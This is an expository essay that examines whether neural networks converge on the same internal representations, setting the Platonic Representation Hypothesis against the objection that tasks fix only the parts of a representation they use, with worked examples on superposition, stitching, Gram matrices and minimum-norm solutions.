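# Surplus Capacity and Idiosyncratic Features: How Much of a Neural Network's Representation Do Its Tasks Fix?

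## The claim that capable models come to represent the world alike

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks, as they become more capable, come to represent the world in the same way, regardless of their design or training data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows that real things cast on a wall. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and sufficiently capable networks would recover the things behind them. If the hypothesis is right, what researchers learn about the inside of one capable model should apply to others.

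The argument for the hypothesis is that few ways of representing the world work for many tasks, so networks that perform many tasks should end up with nearly the same representation. One objection is that a task can shape only what it uses, and a large network usually has more capacity than its tasks need.

### What a network stores

A neural network turns an input into an output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes the sums through a nonlinear function. A common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. A neuron is one position in the resulting list of numbers, and its activation is the number there for a given input. The whole list is the layer's representation of that input. In a layer of 512 neurons, each word of a text becomes a list of 512 numbers, or a point in 512-dimensional space.

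A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as "there is a curve here" or "this text is in Korean". Sometimes a single neuron encodes a feature. For example, several neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, respond to curves. More often, a feature corresponds to a direction across many neurons. The standard example comes from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", so there seems to be a direction for gender. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found it hard to define "feature" strictly, but had in mind a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably devote a neuron. That definition assumes that features recur, so the looser one is more useful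 for asking whether they do.

A layer can hold more features than it has neurons, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) shows with colours. If a layer of two neurons gives red the direction (1, 0) and blue the direction (0, 1), it has no room for green. It can fit all three colours by spacing them evenly around a circle, at (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), but then some different mixtures land on the same point. A dark red, with a third of full red and nothing else, lands on (1/3, 0), and so does a salmon pink made of full red and two thirds each of green and blue. The ambiguity disappears if no colour mixes more than two of the three.

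This arrangement is superposition, and it is useful when features are sparse, meaning that any one input contains only a few of them. Elhage and colleagues saw it emerge when they trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent nine times in ten, the networks stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. So the number of neurons in a layer does not determine how many features it can hold.

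Superposition makes single neurons hard to read. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their remedy was a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

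x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f(x) is the strength of that direction in x. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. From 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues obtained a dictionary of 4,096 features, many with much narrower meanings than the neurons had and with labels such as "Arabic text".

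The size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary does not show how many features the network has, because the person who trains the autoencoder chooses that size. Bricken and colleagues tried sizes from 512 to 131,072. The reconstruction also loses information. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend sparse autoencoders for discovering concepts that nobody had thought to look for, but they report an evaluation on 113 text-classification tasks in which classifiers that used dictionary features did no better than classifiers that used the raw activations.

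The last term, the seed, is the number from which the computer generates a network's random starting weights; in many studies it also determines the order of the training data. Comparing runs that differ only in their seeds is the cleanest test of what the tasks fix, because everything else is equal. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five sizes of language model, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, with two outliers among the fifty runs. On two of those tests, the paper also measured how often runs picked the same individual answers. Agreement settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some of the disagreement presumably comes from guessing, because these are small models, but it means that two runs can earn the same score while missing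 different questions.

### The Anna Karenina scenario

Huh and colleagues built on an older idea from Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), whose *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* described two extreme scenarios. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces internal representations that are incompatible with those of every other run. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, which borrows from Tolstoy's opening remark that happy families are all alike, every successful network ends up with roughly the same internal representations.

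The Anna Karenina scenario predicts that the early layers of one good network should work in another, and that the early layers of a better network should improve a worse one. Bansal and colleagues tested both predictions by stitching networks together. They froze two trained networks, joined the first layers of one to the last layers of the other, and trained a single simple layer in between, which could translate between the two formats but could learn little else. The stitching penalty is the rise in error over the intact network.

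Bansal and colleagues found that image classifiers differing only in their random initialization could be stitched together at every layer with an accuracy loss of at most about 3 percentage points. Stitching networks trained on unlabelled images to networks trained on labelled ones lowered accuracy by up to 5 points. Layers from a network trained on 25,000 pictures improved one trained on 10,000. Stitching in the layers of an untrained network caused a large loss, especially deep in the network, so the joining layer alone does not explain the other results.

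This is good evidence that networks share what their outputs need, but not that they share anything more. Bansal and colleagues point out that if 1,000 coordinates of random noise are appended to a representation, the joining layer learns to discard them and the penalty does not change, whereas centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score for how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs, goes down. They count this in favour of stitching, because useless coordinates do not make a representation different in any way that matters for the task. But it also means that stitching cannot show how much of the whole representation two networks share. In one comparison between a self-supervised and a supervised network, the penalty never exceeded 3 points, while CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers.

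### The hypothesis and its evidence

Huh and colleagues further claim that successful networks converge on a statistical model of the reality that produced the data. They compare networks by their kernels. A network's kernel is a table of the inner products between its representations of every pair of inputs, which measure how similarly it represents them. Two networks with no neuron in common can still have the same kernel, because rotating a representation can change every neuron without changing the inner products. Convergence in this sense therefore concerns how the inputs are arranged, not whether individual neurons match.

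Their first piece of evidence came from 78 vision models. They counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each model could solve and compared which of 1,000 photographs each model placed close together. Models that solved many tasks agreed with one another more than models that solved few. However, 49 of the 78 models share one architecture and one type of training objective and differ in their training images, some of which were synthetic. Part of the disagreement among weak models may therefore come from unusual training images.

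The more striking result compares vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured how many of a picture's ten nearest neighbours matched those of its caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, although neither kind of model had learned from the other's data. The best score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, while chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

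Later work has narrowed the gap a little. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a peak score of 0.143 for one newer pair of models on the same Wikipedia data, and scores above 0.3 on picture collections with cleaner and more informative captions, so some of the shortfall came from poor captions. Pairs of models that both handle images, or both handle text, reach only about 0.5, which means that even networks of the same kind disagree on about half of each input's closest neighbours.

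Herbst and colleagues also compressed the representations to see which parts of them agree. Keeping only the directions that carry 40 percent of the variance preserved the picture-to-text agreement for most models, or improved it slightly. About 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement, although the language models have between 1,536 and 5,120. Much of each representation therefore plays no part in the agreement. But the measure is coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that neighbours among only a thousand pictures reflect only broad categories. A hundred dimensions might be enough for those, while finer agreement goes unmeasured. Koepke and colleagues also dispute that the agreement keeps growing as language models get stronger, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, attribute much of the apparent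 global convergence to the width and depth of the networks.

### Three pressures

Why should networks converge at all? Huh and colleagues name three pressures, each of which they put forward as a hypothesis of its own.

The Multitask Scaling Hypothesis is that there are "fewer representations that are competent for N tasks" than for some smaller number M. Every task, and every training example, is a constraint, and a representation that satisfies all N constraints also satisfies any M of them. Adding tasks can therefore shrink the set of workable representations but never enlarge it. How fast the set shrinks depends on the tasks, since one that demands nothing new removes nothing. Huh and colleagues count predicting text as a large bundle of tasks, so they expect the representations of language models to be tightly constrained.

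The Capacity Hypothesis reads, "Bigger models are more likely to converge to a shared representation than smaller models." The argument for it assumes that there is one best representation for the usual training objectives. Two small networks may both be unable to express it and end up with different compromises, while two large ones can both reach it. If many representations are equally good, however, a larger network can reach more of them, so by the same reasoning larger networks would be less likely to converge.

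Huh and colleagues see this problem and ask what would stop a model with a billion parameters from learning an overly complicated representation of its own. Their answer is the Simplicity Bias Hypothesis, which holds that deep networks are "biased toward finding simple fits to the data", and that bigger networks are more strongly biased. Part of the bias comes from deliberate measures such as weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, and part appears without them. Most of the case against private content in spare capacity depends on this pressure, because the other two pressures concern what a network must be able to do and what it is able to reach.

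An experiment by Bansal and colleagues lends the claim some support. They trained a network only to tell animals from objects, and the first half of its layers worked as well in a ten-way classifier as that classifier's own layers did. The two-way task did not require representations that could support ten-way classification, so something else, perhaps the images, the architecture or the training procedure, led the network to learn them.

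Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that must do well at many tasks. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and a narrow purpose may allow shortcuts that have nothing to do with the wider world. Huh and colleagues also accept that two models cannot converge on information that only one of them receives. For example, no caption conveys everything about watching a total solar eclipse.

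In one idealised case they can show that the pressure reaches everything. Imagine a world of discrete events, each of which has exactly one image and exactly one description. A learner sees pairs of observations and must tell pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random, and its only means of answering is the inner product of the two representations. With enough data, the best inner product for observations a and b is

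log [P(a | b) / P(a)],

plus a constant. This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often a turns up near b than it does in general. It depends only on how often events occur together, and those frequencies are the same whether the learner sees images or descriptions. Both learners therefore arrive at the same kernel, up to the constant.

The proof works because the inner product is the learner's answer. Every coordinate contributes to it, so an extra coordinate with content of its own would shift the answers and make them worse. But in an ordinary network, later layers read a hidden layer through weights, and a coordinate whose weights are all zero can hold anything without changing the output. More tasks, greater size and a bias towards simple fits might constrain every part of such a layer, or only the part that the outputs depend on.

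## The objection: a task fixes only the part of a representation that it uses

The objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training constrains a network's outputs.
2. The outputs depend only on what later layers read from a hidden layer.
3. Networks have more capacity than their tasks need.
4. Nothing else fixes what the surplus holds.
5. So equally competent networks may share a core and differ elsewhere.

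The conclusion is only about what is possible. It is also compatible with much of the Platonic argument, because more tasks could still enlarge the core while leaving the surplus as unconstrained as before. The objection is to the step from "the same core" to "nearly the same representation".

Huh and colleagues themselves write that agreement on the training data "does not prohibit the models from developing distinct internal representations", and they reply to premise 4 by appealing to the simplicity bias.

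### Four photographs

Suppose a network's only task is to tell animals from vehicles in four photographs: a black cat facing left, a white dog facing right, a black car facing right and a white van facing left. One hidden unit with activations (1, 1, 0, 0) is enough, because the output layer can multiply them by 1 to get 1 for the animals and 0 for the vehicles.

Now add a second unit whose outgoing weight is zero. In network A it responds to black things, with activations (3, 0, 3, 0). In network B it responds to things that face left, with activations (3, 0, 0, 3). The output layer multiplies either one by zero, so the two networks give identical answers. Their kernels, also called Gram matrices, look quite different:

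| | A: cat | A: dog | A: car | A: van | B: cat | B: dog | B: car | B: van |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| van | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The cat resembles the car in A and the van in B. The cosine between the two tables is the sum of the products of matching entries, 100 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 103, divided by the sum of squares of either table, 346. That is about 0.30, where identical tables would score 1. CKA, which subtracts each unit's average first, is even lower, at 1/82, or about 0.01. Both scores are low because the second unit, which does nothing, accounts for 18 of the total squared activation of 20 in each network.

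If the second unit's activations shrink from 3 to 0.1, the cosine rises to 0.9999, though the outputs do not change. Scores of this kind weight a feature by its size, whether or not the network uses it, so a high score is compatible with any number of unused features, provided they are small.

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) carried out the same manipulation on trained networks. Their task was XOR, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Networks with two ReLU neurons, trained from random starting weights, reached six distinct solutions, which fell into two families with nearly uncorrelated Gram matrices. Theiss and colleagues then took a network from one family, gave it a neuron from the other family with an outgoing weight of zero, duplicated that neuron and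 rescaled the copies. The network still computed exactly the same function, but its Gram matrix moved towards that of the other family. Because they built this network by hand, the result shows that such networks exist but not how often training produces them.

### Redundant, idle and idiosyncratic features

The "black" unit in network A is idle, meaning it is present in the activations but does not affect the output. It is also idiosyncratic, meaning it appears in one training run and has no match in another under a stated matching rule. A feature is redundant if it repeats information the network already carries elsewhere. None of these three properties implies another, as four cases show.

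| Feature | Redundant | Idle | Idiosyncratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Black", with zero outgoing weight, in A only | no | yes | yes |
| "Black", with zero outgoing weight, in both networks | no | yes | no |
| Two half-weight copies of "animal", in both networks | yes | no | no |
| "First input without the second", in one of two XOR networks | no | no | yes |

The copies of "animal" are redundant, but the output layer uses both, and deleting one would halve the output. Something similar can happen in trained networks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes networks that learn to draw a skull by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. A skull is symmetric, so one representation could serve both sides, but ordinary training usually produces two uncorrelated pathways, and the picture depends on both. For large models, the paper argues only that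 this is possible in theory.

Two networks can compute XOR correctly on all four inputs using different features. One has a unit that is active when only the first input is on and another that is active when only the second is on, and it adds the two. The other has a unit that counts how many inputs are on and a unit that is active only when both are, and it subtracts twice the second unit's activation from the count. The first network uses its unit for "first input without the second", and no other unit duplicates it, but the counting network has no equivalent because it represents (1, 0) and (0, 1) identically.

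These two networks have no spare capacity, since a single ReLU neuron cannot solve XOR. They differ because the task fixes their output at only four points. When both inputs are 0.5, the network that adds outputs 0 and the network that counts outputs 1. So the objection's conclusion can be true even where its premise about spare capacity is false, since only the idle features need that capacity.

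### How much later layers read

When there are two possible answers, as in the animal network, the output layer uses only one direction of the hidden layer. The objection is much weaker for language models, because they must choose among tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words).

The last step in a language model is simple enough to analyse exactly. The model has a vector g(y) for every token y. Given a text x with final representation f(x), it assigns each token the probability

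p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y)).

Adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between token vectors matter. If f(x) has three dimensions but all these differences lie in a plane, the component of f(x) perpendicular to the plane has no effect on the probabilities and could take any value. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove in *All or None* that, in general, two models give the same probabilities for every text if and only if the parts of f and g that enter the inner product are related by an invertible linear map. That part of f has the same number of dimensions in both models, even if the models have different widths. The rest of f "can be arbitrarily distorted".

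That is premise 2 in exact form, and it also shows when the premise has little consequence. If the representations and the token differences both span the whole space, and the two models have the same width, the last layer is fixed except for a linear map. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, comes close to this case. Its smallest version has 50,257 token vectors in 768 dimensions. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that the strength with which the token matrix reads its 768 independent directions, ranked from strongest to weakest, falls to almost zero only after about the 755th. The remaining dozen or so directions seem to have no effect on the output.

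Even these ignored directions can affect the output. Some neurons with unusually large weights write almost exclusively into them, and *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) explains their effect. Just before the token matrix, GPT-2 divides each representation by its spread. A neuron that adds a large value in an ignored direction increases the spread, which shrinks everything else. The likely next tokens keep nearly the same order, but their probabilities become more even, so the model is less confident. The photographs show the same effect if the output layer first divides each picture's activations by their length. The cat's activations are (1, 3), so its score as an animal falls from 1 to about 0.32, while the dog's stays at 1. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) suggests that these "entropy neurons" may also help regulate when a model copies from its context. A unit is therefore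 idle only if its outgoing weight is zero and it has no influence through any rescaling.

None of this is enough to defend the strong form of convergence. One reason is that a linear map can stretch some directions and squeeze others. If one model triples a coordinate of its last layer and divides the matching token weights by three, its predictions stay the same but its Gram matrix changes. So a layer can have a different kernel from its counterpart in another model even if the task uses all of it.

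The theorem also requires exactly equal probabilities, which training does not produce. Marconato and colleagues note that a model of fixed width may not be able to express the true distribution, and that the formula gives every text a probability above zero, although some strings never occur. Nearly equal probabilities guarantee much less. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose predictions are very close in KL divergence (a standard measure of the gap between probability distributions), but whose representations are highly dissimilar and related by a non-linear map.

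The theorem covers only the final representation. In a middle layer, a feature counts as used if any later layer draws on it for any prediction. Predicting text gives most features some use. The colour of a cat is irrelevant to "animal or vehicle?", but it matters for the word after "The cat in the photograph is". I therefore expect few features of a language model to be completely unused and a great many to matter only rarely. Training barely constrains a feature that matters for one word in a million.

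### Whether there is room to spare

It is safe to assume that an image classifier with a handful of classes has more capacity than it needs, but there is evidence that language models have too little. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from the observation that a language model must fit more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as more abstract concepts, into at most a few thousand dimensions.

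Liu and colleagues trained small networks to compress many features (10,240 in the main experiment) into a layer of m dimensions and then recover them. In strong superposition, where the layer stores every feature, the features' directions overlap, and the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m. Each overlap mixes a little of one feature into another, so the error also falls roughly as 1/m. They then treated tokens as features in four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between token vectors again fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on width fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04.

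If these models had dimensions to spare, extra width should not keep reducing loss like this. The inference has a gap, though, because wider models also have more parameters everywhere else, and the small networks have no counterpart to the layers that process text. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, accepts that the measurements support one interpretation of the token matrix, but not that they identify why loss falls in the network as a whole.

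In the animal network, the unused "black" unit had its own coordinate, so it did no harm. In a crowded layer, its direction would overlap with directions in use and add noise to them, so training would tend to remove it.

Networks with crowded features can still differ, however. Elhage and colleagues found five features arranged as a pentagon. If all five matter equally, a network could place them around the circle in any of 12 orders that no rotation or reflection turns into one another. Neighbouring features have an inner product of about 0.31 and non-neighbours about −0.81, so two networks with different orders would have different Gram matrices even though both store and use the same five features.

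A network's surplus capacity depends on its size relative to the demands of its tasks, and developers usually increase both together. Theiss and colleagues use this point against the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis. Harder tasks leave fewer solutions for a network of fixed size, but if the network grows along with the tasks, the set of solutions need not shrink.

### What else could fix the surplus

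Weight decay is the most obvious way to remove the unused "black" unit. Suppose each training step removes a ten-thousandth of every weight. The unit's outgoing weight is zero, so no error signal reaches its incoming weights to offset the decay. Its activation falls from 3 to 0.1 after about 34,000 steps, by which time the two networks have almost the same Gram matrix. The "animal" unit remains because shrinking it increases the error.

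Weight decay has no such effect on redundant features. If we replace the "animal" unit with two copies and divide the incoming and outgoing weights of each by √2, the output, the total squared weight and the Gram matrix all stay the same. Dropout, which Huh and colleagues also mention as a source of simplicity, switches off random units during training. This probably encourages spare copies, since a network that has them loses less when one unit is switched off.

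Decay can also remove features that the task does use. In the small networks of Liu and colleagues, with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions, strong decay left roughly as many stored features as there were dimensions, mostly the most common ones, while weak decay left nearly all of them. Liu and colleagues add that developers of language models use decay mainly to keep training stable, and the models they examined were in strong superposition anyway. In practice, then, decay may be too weak to reduce a language model to only the features it needs. It does make large unused features unlikely, and GPT-2's entropy neurons are consistent with this. Their weights incurred a large decay penalty and appeared to do nothing, but the neurons turned out to have a function.

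Theiss and colleagues support this with a proof that, under certain conditions, the smallest weights that compute a given function leave no idle part. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) prove a similar result for linear networks in *Not all solutions are created equal*. But these results apply to a fixed function, and the two XOR networks compute different functions. Weight decay can still favour the network that adds. When each unit's weights are balanced to minimise the total squared weight, that total is about 5.7 for the network that adds and about 9.8 for the network that counts. This doesn't show that a training run that had settled on counting would ever switch to adding.

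The training procedure may also select a representation without any explicit penalty. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study a type of deep linear network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. They show that when two such networks differ in width, depth and training data, every layer of one still learns the same representation as every layer of the other, up to a rotation. Most weight settings that minimise the error lack this property, but SGD finds the ones that have it. Ziyin and Chuang attribute this to "entropic forces", which arise because SGD is irreversible. They also identify at least six ways the match can break. In their model, premise 4 is false because of SGD and not because of the tasks, which also allow mismatched solutions.

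## What can be proved about networks with more units than the task needs

In the networks of Ziyin and Chuang, the training method determined which of many equally good representations the network learned. Braun and colleagues worked out every solution for one simple kind of network, a linear network with a single hidden layer. It multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₁ to get the hidden representation h = W₁x, then multiplies h by a second matrix W₂ to get the output. Because there is no nonlinearity in between, the network computes the same function as the single matrix W₂W₁, and many pairs of matrices have the same product.

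### Linear networks

Suppose a network with two hidden units must copy two numbers, x₁ and x₂. It can store each number in its own unit, or it can store x₁ + 0.9x₂ in one unit and 0.44x₂ in the other, because the output weights can undo the mixture. Both versions copy perfectly and, like the two XOR networks, have no spare units. But the hidden representations of the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an inner product of 0 in the unmixed network and 0.9 in the mixed one, where 1 would mean the representations are identical.

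Braun and colleagues sort the solutions into four classes, which all reach the lowest possible training error but differ in what else they minimise.

| Class | What it also minimises | Gram matrix of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solution | nothing | almost free |
| Least-squares solution | squared entries of the product W₂W₁ | almost free |
| Minimum representation norm | squared hidden activations on the training data, plus squared entries of W₂ | unique |
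| Minimum weight norm | squared entries of W₁ and W₂ | unique |

The least-squares condition fixes the network's output on inputs unlike any in its training data, so all least-squares solutions compute the same function. Their hidden layers can still differ as much as those of the general solutions. A network in either class can mix the input directions that the task needs, as in the copying example, as long as it keeps them distinguishable. It can also represent directions that vary in the training data but don't affect the output. This does require spare units, because the output weights must be able to separate the irrelevant directions from the relevant ones.

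To show how little the task constrains these two classes, Braun and colleagues used a task in which each input is a random vector that stands for an item, and the output is a list of ones and zeros that places the item in a hierarchy, much as "canary" falls under "bird" and "animal". In one solution they found, the hidden representations of the items form the shape of an elephant. The outputs are correct and the Gram matrix is highly structured, but that structure has nothing to do with the hierarchy.

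In both minimum-norm classes, the training data determine the Gram matrix completely, which rules out the elephant and leaves only a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer free. In the copying task, the squared weights add up to 4 for the unmixed network and about 12.5 for the mixed one, so a preference for small weights selects the unmixed geometry. The two classes generally have different Gram matrices, though these coincide if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In the hierarchy task, the matrix with minimum representation norm shows items as more similar the closer they are in the hierarchy, while the matrix with minimum weight norm blends the hierarchy with accidental similarities between the random input vectors. So even in a linear network, a bias towards simplicity determines the representation only if we know which quantity the bias keeps small.

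Selecting for better generalisation would not lead a network to one of these classes, since Braun and colleagues prove that solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset can still have almost any hidden geometry. Selecting for robustness to input noise leads to the least-squares class, which leaves the geometry just as free. Robustness to weight noise does constrain the geometry. When the weights are noisy, the expected loss grows with the squared hidden activations plus the squared output weights, which is the quantity that defines the minimum-representation-norm class. In the mixed copying network, for example, the output weights multiply the second hidden unit by 2.3, so any error in that unit more than doubles by the time it reaches the output. If this carries over to larger networks, greater competence alone would not make their representations more alike, but training them to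 tolerate disturbed weights would.

They also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 ReLU neurons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Ordinary training from small starting weights gave a Gram matrix that grouped the images by digit. Further optimisation rearranged the hidden activations of 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants. The network kept the same predicted label for every training image, although its exact outputs could change. But the Gram matrix also lost its grouping by digit when they used only changes that preserve the output exactly, such as adding neurons with zero outgoing weight. Without noise in the weights, none of the changes raised the error on new images. With noise, the altered networks got worse faster than the original, although networks with duplicated neurons held up better than the rest because the copies averaged out some of the noise.

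Training is unlikely to produce a hidden layer that depicts an elephant, so the result matters more for interpreting measurements of similarity. In the linear networks, Braun and colleagues tested how well a linear regression could predict one network's hidden layer from another's. The score depended mainly on the class of the solutions and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function. A hidden layer that keeps all the information in the input, including directions irrelevant to the task, predicts almost any other layer well.

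### One nonlinear layer

A nonlinearity removes most of the freedom to mix units. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the output weights can no longer undo an arbitrary mixture. For networks with one nonlinear hidden layer, Theiss and colleagues catalogued ways of changing the weights that still leave the output the same for every input, and proved that all of them reduce to adding, duplicating and scaling features.

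Scaling might double a neuron's activations and halve its outgoing weights. Duplicating replaces a neuron with copies whose outgoing weights add up to the original's. Adding brings in a new feature with no net effect on the output. The new neuron may have an outgoing weight of zero, like the unused unit in the four-photograph example, or there may be two copies of it with outgoing weights of 1 and −1. Deleting either copy would change the output, so a search for neurons with no effect would miss the pair.

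These operations split the Gram matrix into two parts:

Gram matrix = Σ γ f fᵀ (essential) + Σ γ′ u uᵀ (auxiliary).

Each f or u lists one feature's activations across the inputs, and each product f fᵀ is the table of similarities that this feature alone would produce. A ReLU neuron bends the network's function along the line where the neuron switches on. If the bends of all the neurons that share a line do not cancel, the function itself has a crease there, and every network in the family must have at least one neuron on that line. These essential features form a shared core in the strict sense, at any width. But the weights γ and γ′ can take any positive values in a ReLU network, so the core need not account for much of the Gram matrix.

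For example, one of the XOR solutions that Theiss and colleagues found has the two neurons ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 2). Here each input is −1 for off and 1 for on, and the weights are rescaled for easier arithmetic. Adding 1 to the first neuron's activation and subtracting half of the second's gives the XOR of the inputs. For the inputs "neither", "first only", "second only" and "both", the two neurons' activations are (0, 0, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 4, 2), and the inner products between the activations for the six pairs of different inputs are 0, 8, 4, 0, 0 and 8.

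Suppose we add a neuron that counts the inputs that are on, with activations (0, 6, 6, 12) and an outgoing weight of zero. The network's output stays the same for every input, but the six inner products become 0, 8, 4, 36, 72 and 80. Their correlation with the original six is 0.08. Their correlation with the geometry of a network that solves XOR by counting, and so computes a different function, is 0.99.

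Wider networks allow more such changes. Theiss and colleagues fix a reference Gram matrix, which could come from brain recordings, and compare it with the Gram matrices of all networks of a given width that compute the same function and that their operations can turn into one another. The gap between the highest and lowest correlation with the reference grows with every added neuron until it reaches a maximum that doesn't depend on the function. For almost any set of images that has no more images than each image has pixels, the correlations range from nearly −1 to nearly 1.

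With P test inputs, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to guarantee the full range. That is 4,949 extra neurons for 100 images and 523,775 for the 1,024 captioned pictures that Huh and colleagues used. The formula therefore does not guarantee complete freedom over a large test set for a layer with a few thousand neurons. Such a layer may still have a good deal of freedom, since the formula gives a sufficient width and not a necessary one.

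Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 two-neuron networks on XOR, and 296 reached almost zero error. Of these, 140 belonged to one family of solutions and 156 to the other, so the seed determined which of two unrelated geometries a network learned, with roughly equal odds. These networks were too small to show how many unneeded neurons remain after training in a wide network.

### Choosing the smallest weights

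Minimum-norm selection is the closest thing to Huh and colleagues' simplicity bias that can be stated exactly. Of all the weights that compute a given function, it selects those with the smallest sum of squares. Theiss and colleagues show that the auxiliary part of the Gram matrix then disappears, and each essential feature's weight γ equals the total strength of its connections to the output. Features that matter more to the function therefore contribute more to the Gram matrix, which is how people usually interpret it.

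In the XOR networks, the selected geometry is the same whether the layer has two neurons or two thousand. So if training found the smallest weights for a given function, surplus capacity would not change the geometry in these networks.

That is not true of every function. Take a tent, which rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Three neurons can build it as

ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1),

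and so can their mirror images,

ReLU(−x − 1) − 2 ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−x + 1).

At x = 2 the activations are (3, 2, 1) in one network and (0, 0, 0) in the other. Once each neuron has equally large incoming and outgoing weights, both networks have the same total squared weight, about 9.7, and no network that computes the tent can have less. A layer of three to five neurons therefore has two minimum-norm geometries. A layer of six or more can combine the two versions in any proportion, which gives a continuous range of minimum-norm geometries, so extra width leaves the geometry less determined even when the weights are as small as possible.

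Multiplying each essential neuron's incoming weight and bias by its outgoing weight gives one vector per neuron. If these vectors are linearly independent, there is only one minimum-norm geometry. The tent's vectors are not independent, because (1, 1) − 2(1, 0) + (1, −1) = (0, 0). No one has shown how often large trained networks meet this condition.

These results assume a fixed function, but a task usually allows many. We can also use weight size to choose among the functions. The six XOR solutions all separate right answers from wrong ones by the same margin, so we can compare their weights directly. The smallest possible total is about 7.5 for four of them and 4 for the other two, leaving aside the constant added at the output, which is equally large in all six. One of the two smaller solutions has a neuron for "first only" and a neuron for "second only", while the other has a neuron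 for "neither" and a neuron for "both". No input activates neurons in both networks, so their Gram matrices have nothing in common, and weight size gives no reason to prefer either. These were also the two most common results of training, with 83 and 88 of the 296 runs. In the earlier comparison, where the inputs were 0 and 1, weight decay did favour one network, so whether a preference for small weights selects a single solution can depend on something as incidental as how we encode the inputs.

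### A guarantee of matching neurons

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) make the opposing case in *Contravariance Theory*. The title refers to an idea that Yamins had earlier developed with Rosa Cao, that harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways. This idea is close to the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis, and the new paper makes it precise. Its main result is that a loose kind of similarity implies a strict one.

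"Weak alignment", the looser kind, means we can turn one network's layer into the other's with a linear map plus a constant, and recover the original from the result. "Strong alignment", the stricter kind, means the neurons pair off one to one, with each neuron a multiple of its partner. Both definitions apply to the weighted sums before the nonlinearity. The copying networks are weakly but not strongly aligned, because neurons in one network mix values that the other network represents in separate neurons.

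The theorem also needs the notion of a "used" neuron. For ReLU, a neuron is used if the inputs carry its weighted sum across zero, if the next layer reads it with a nonzero weight, and if no other neuron in the layer switches on in exactly the same place. Let m be the smallest number of used neurons in the layer with which any network of the same design could reach the required loss, and let d be the number of neurons the layer has. If two networks are weakly aligned both at this layer and at the next one, then

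share of matched neurons ≥ m/d.

The proof uses the creases in each network, which are the places where a neuron's weighted sum crosses zero and the slope of its output changes abruptly. Elsewhere the output changes smoothly. A linear map can tilt or stretch a crease but cannot create or remove one, so if linear maps connect the two networks both before and after the nonlinearity, their creases must lie in the same places. Two weighted sums that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other, so the neurons they belong to are partners.

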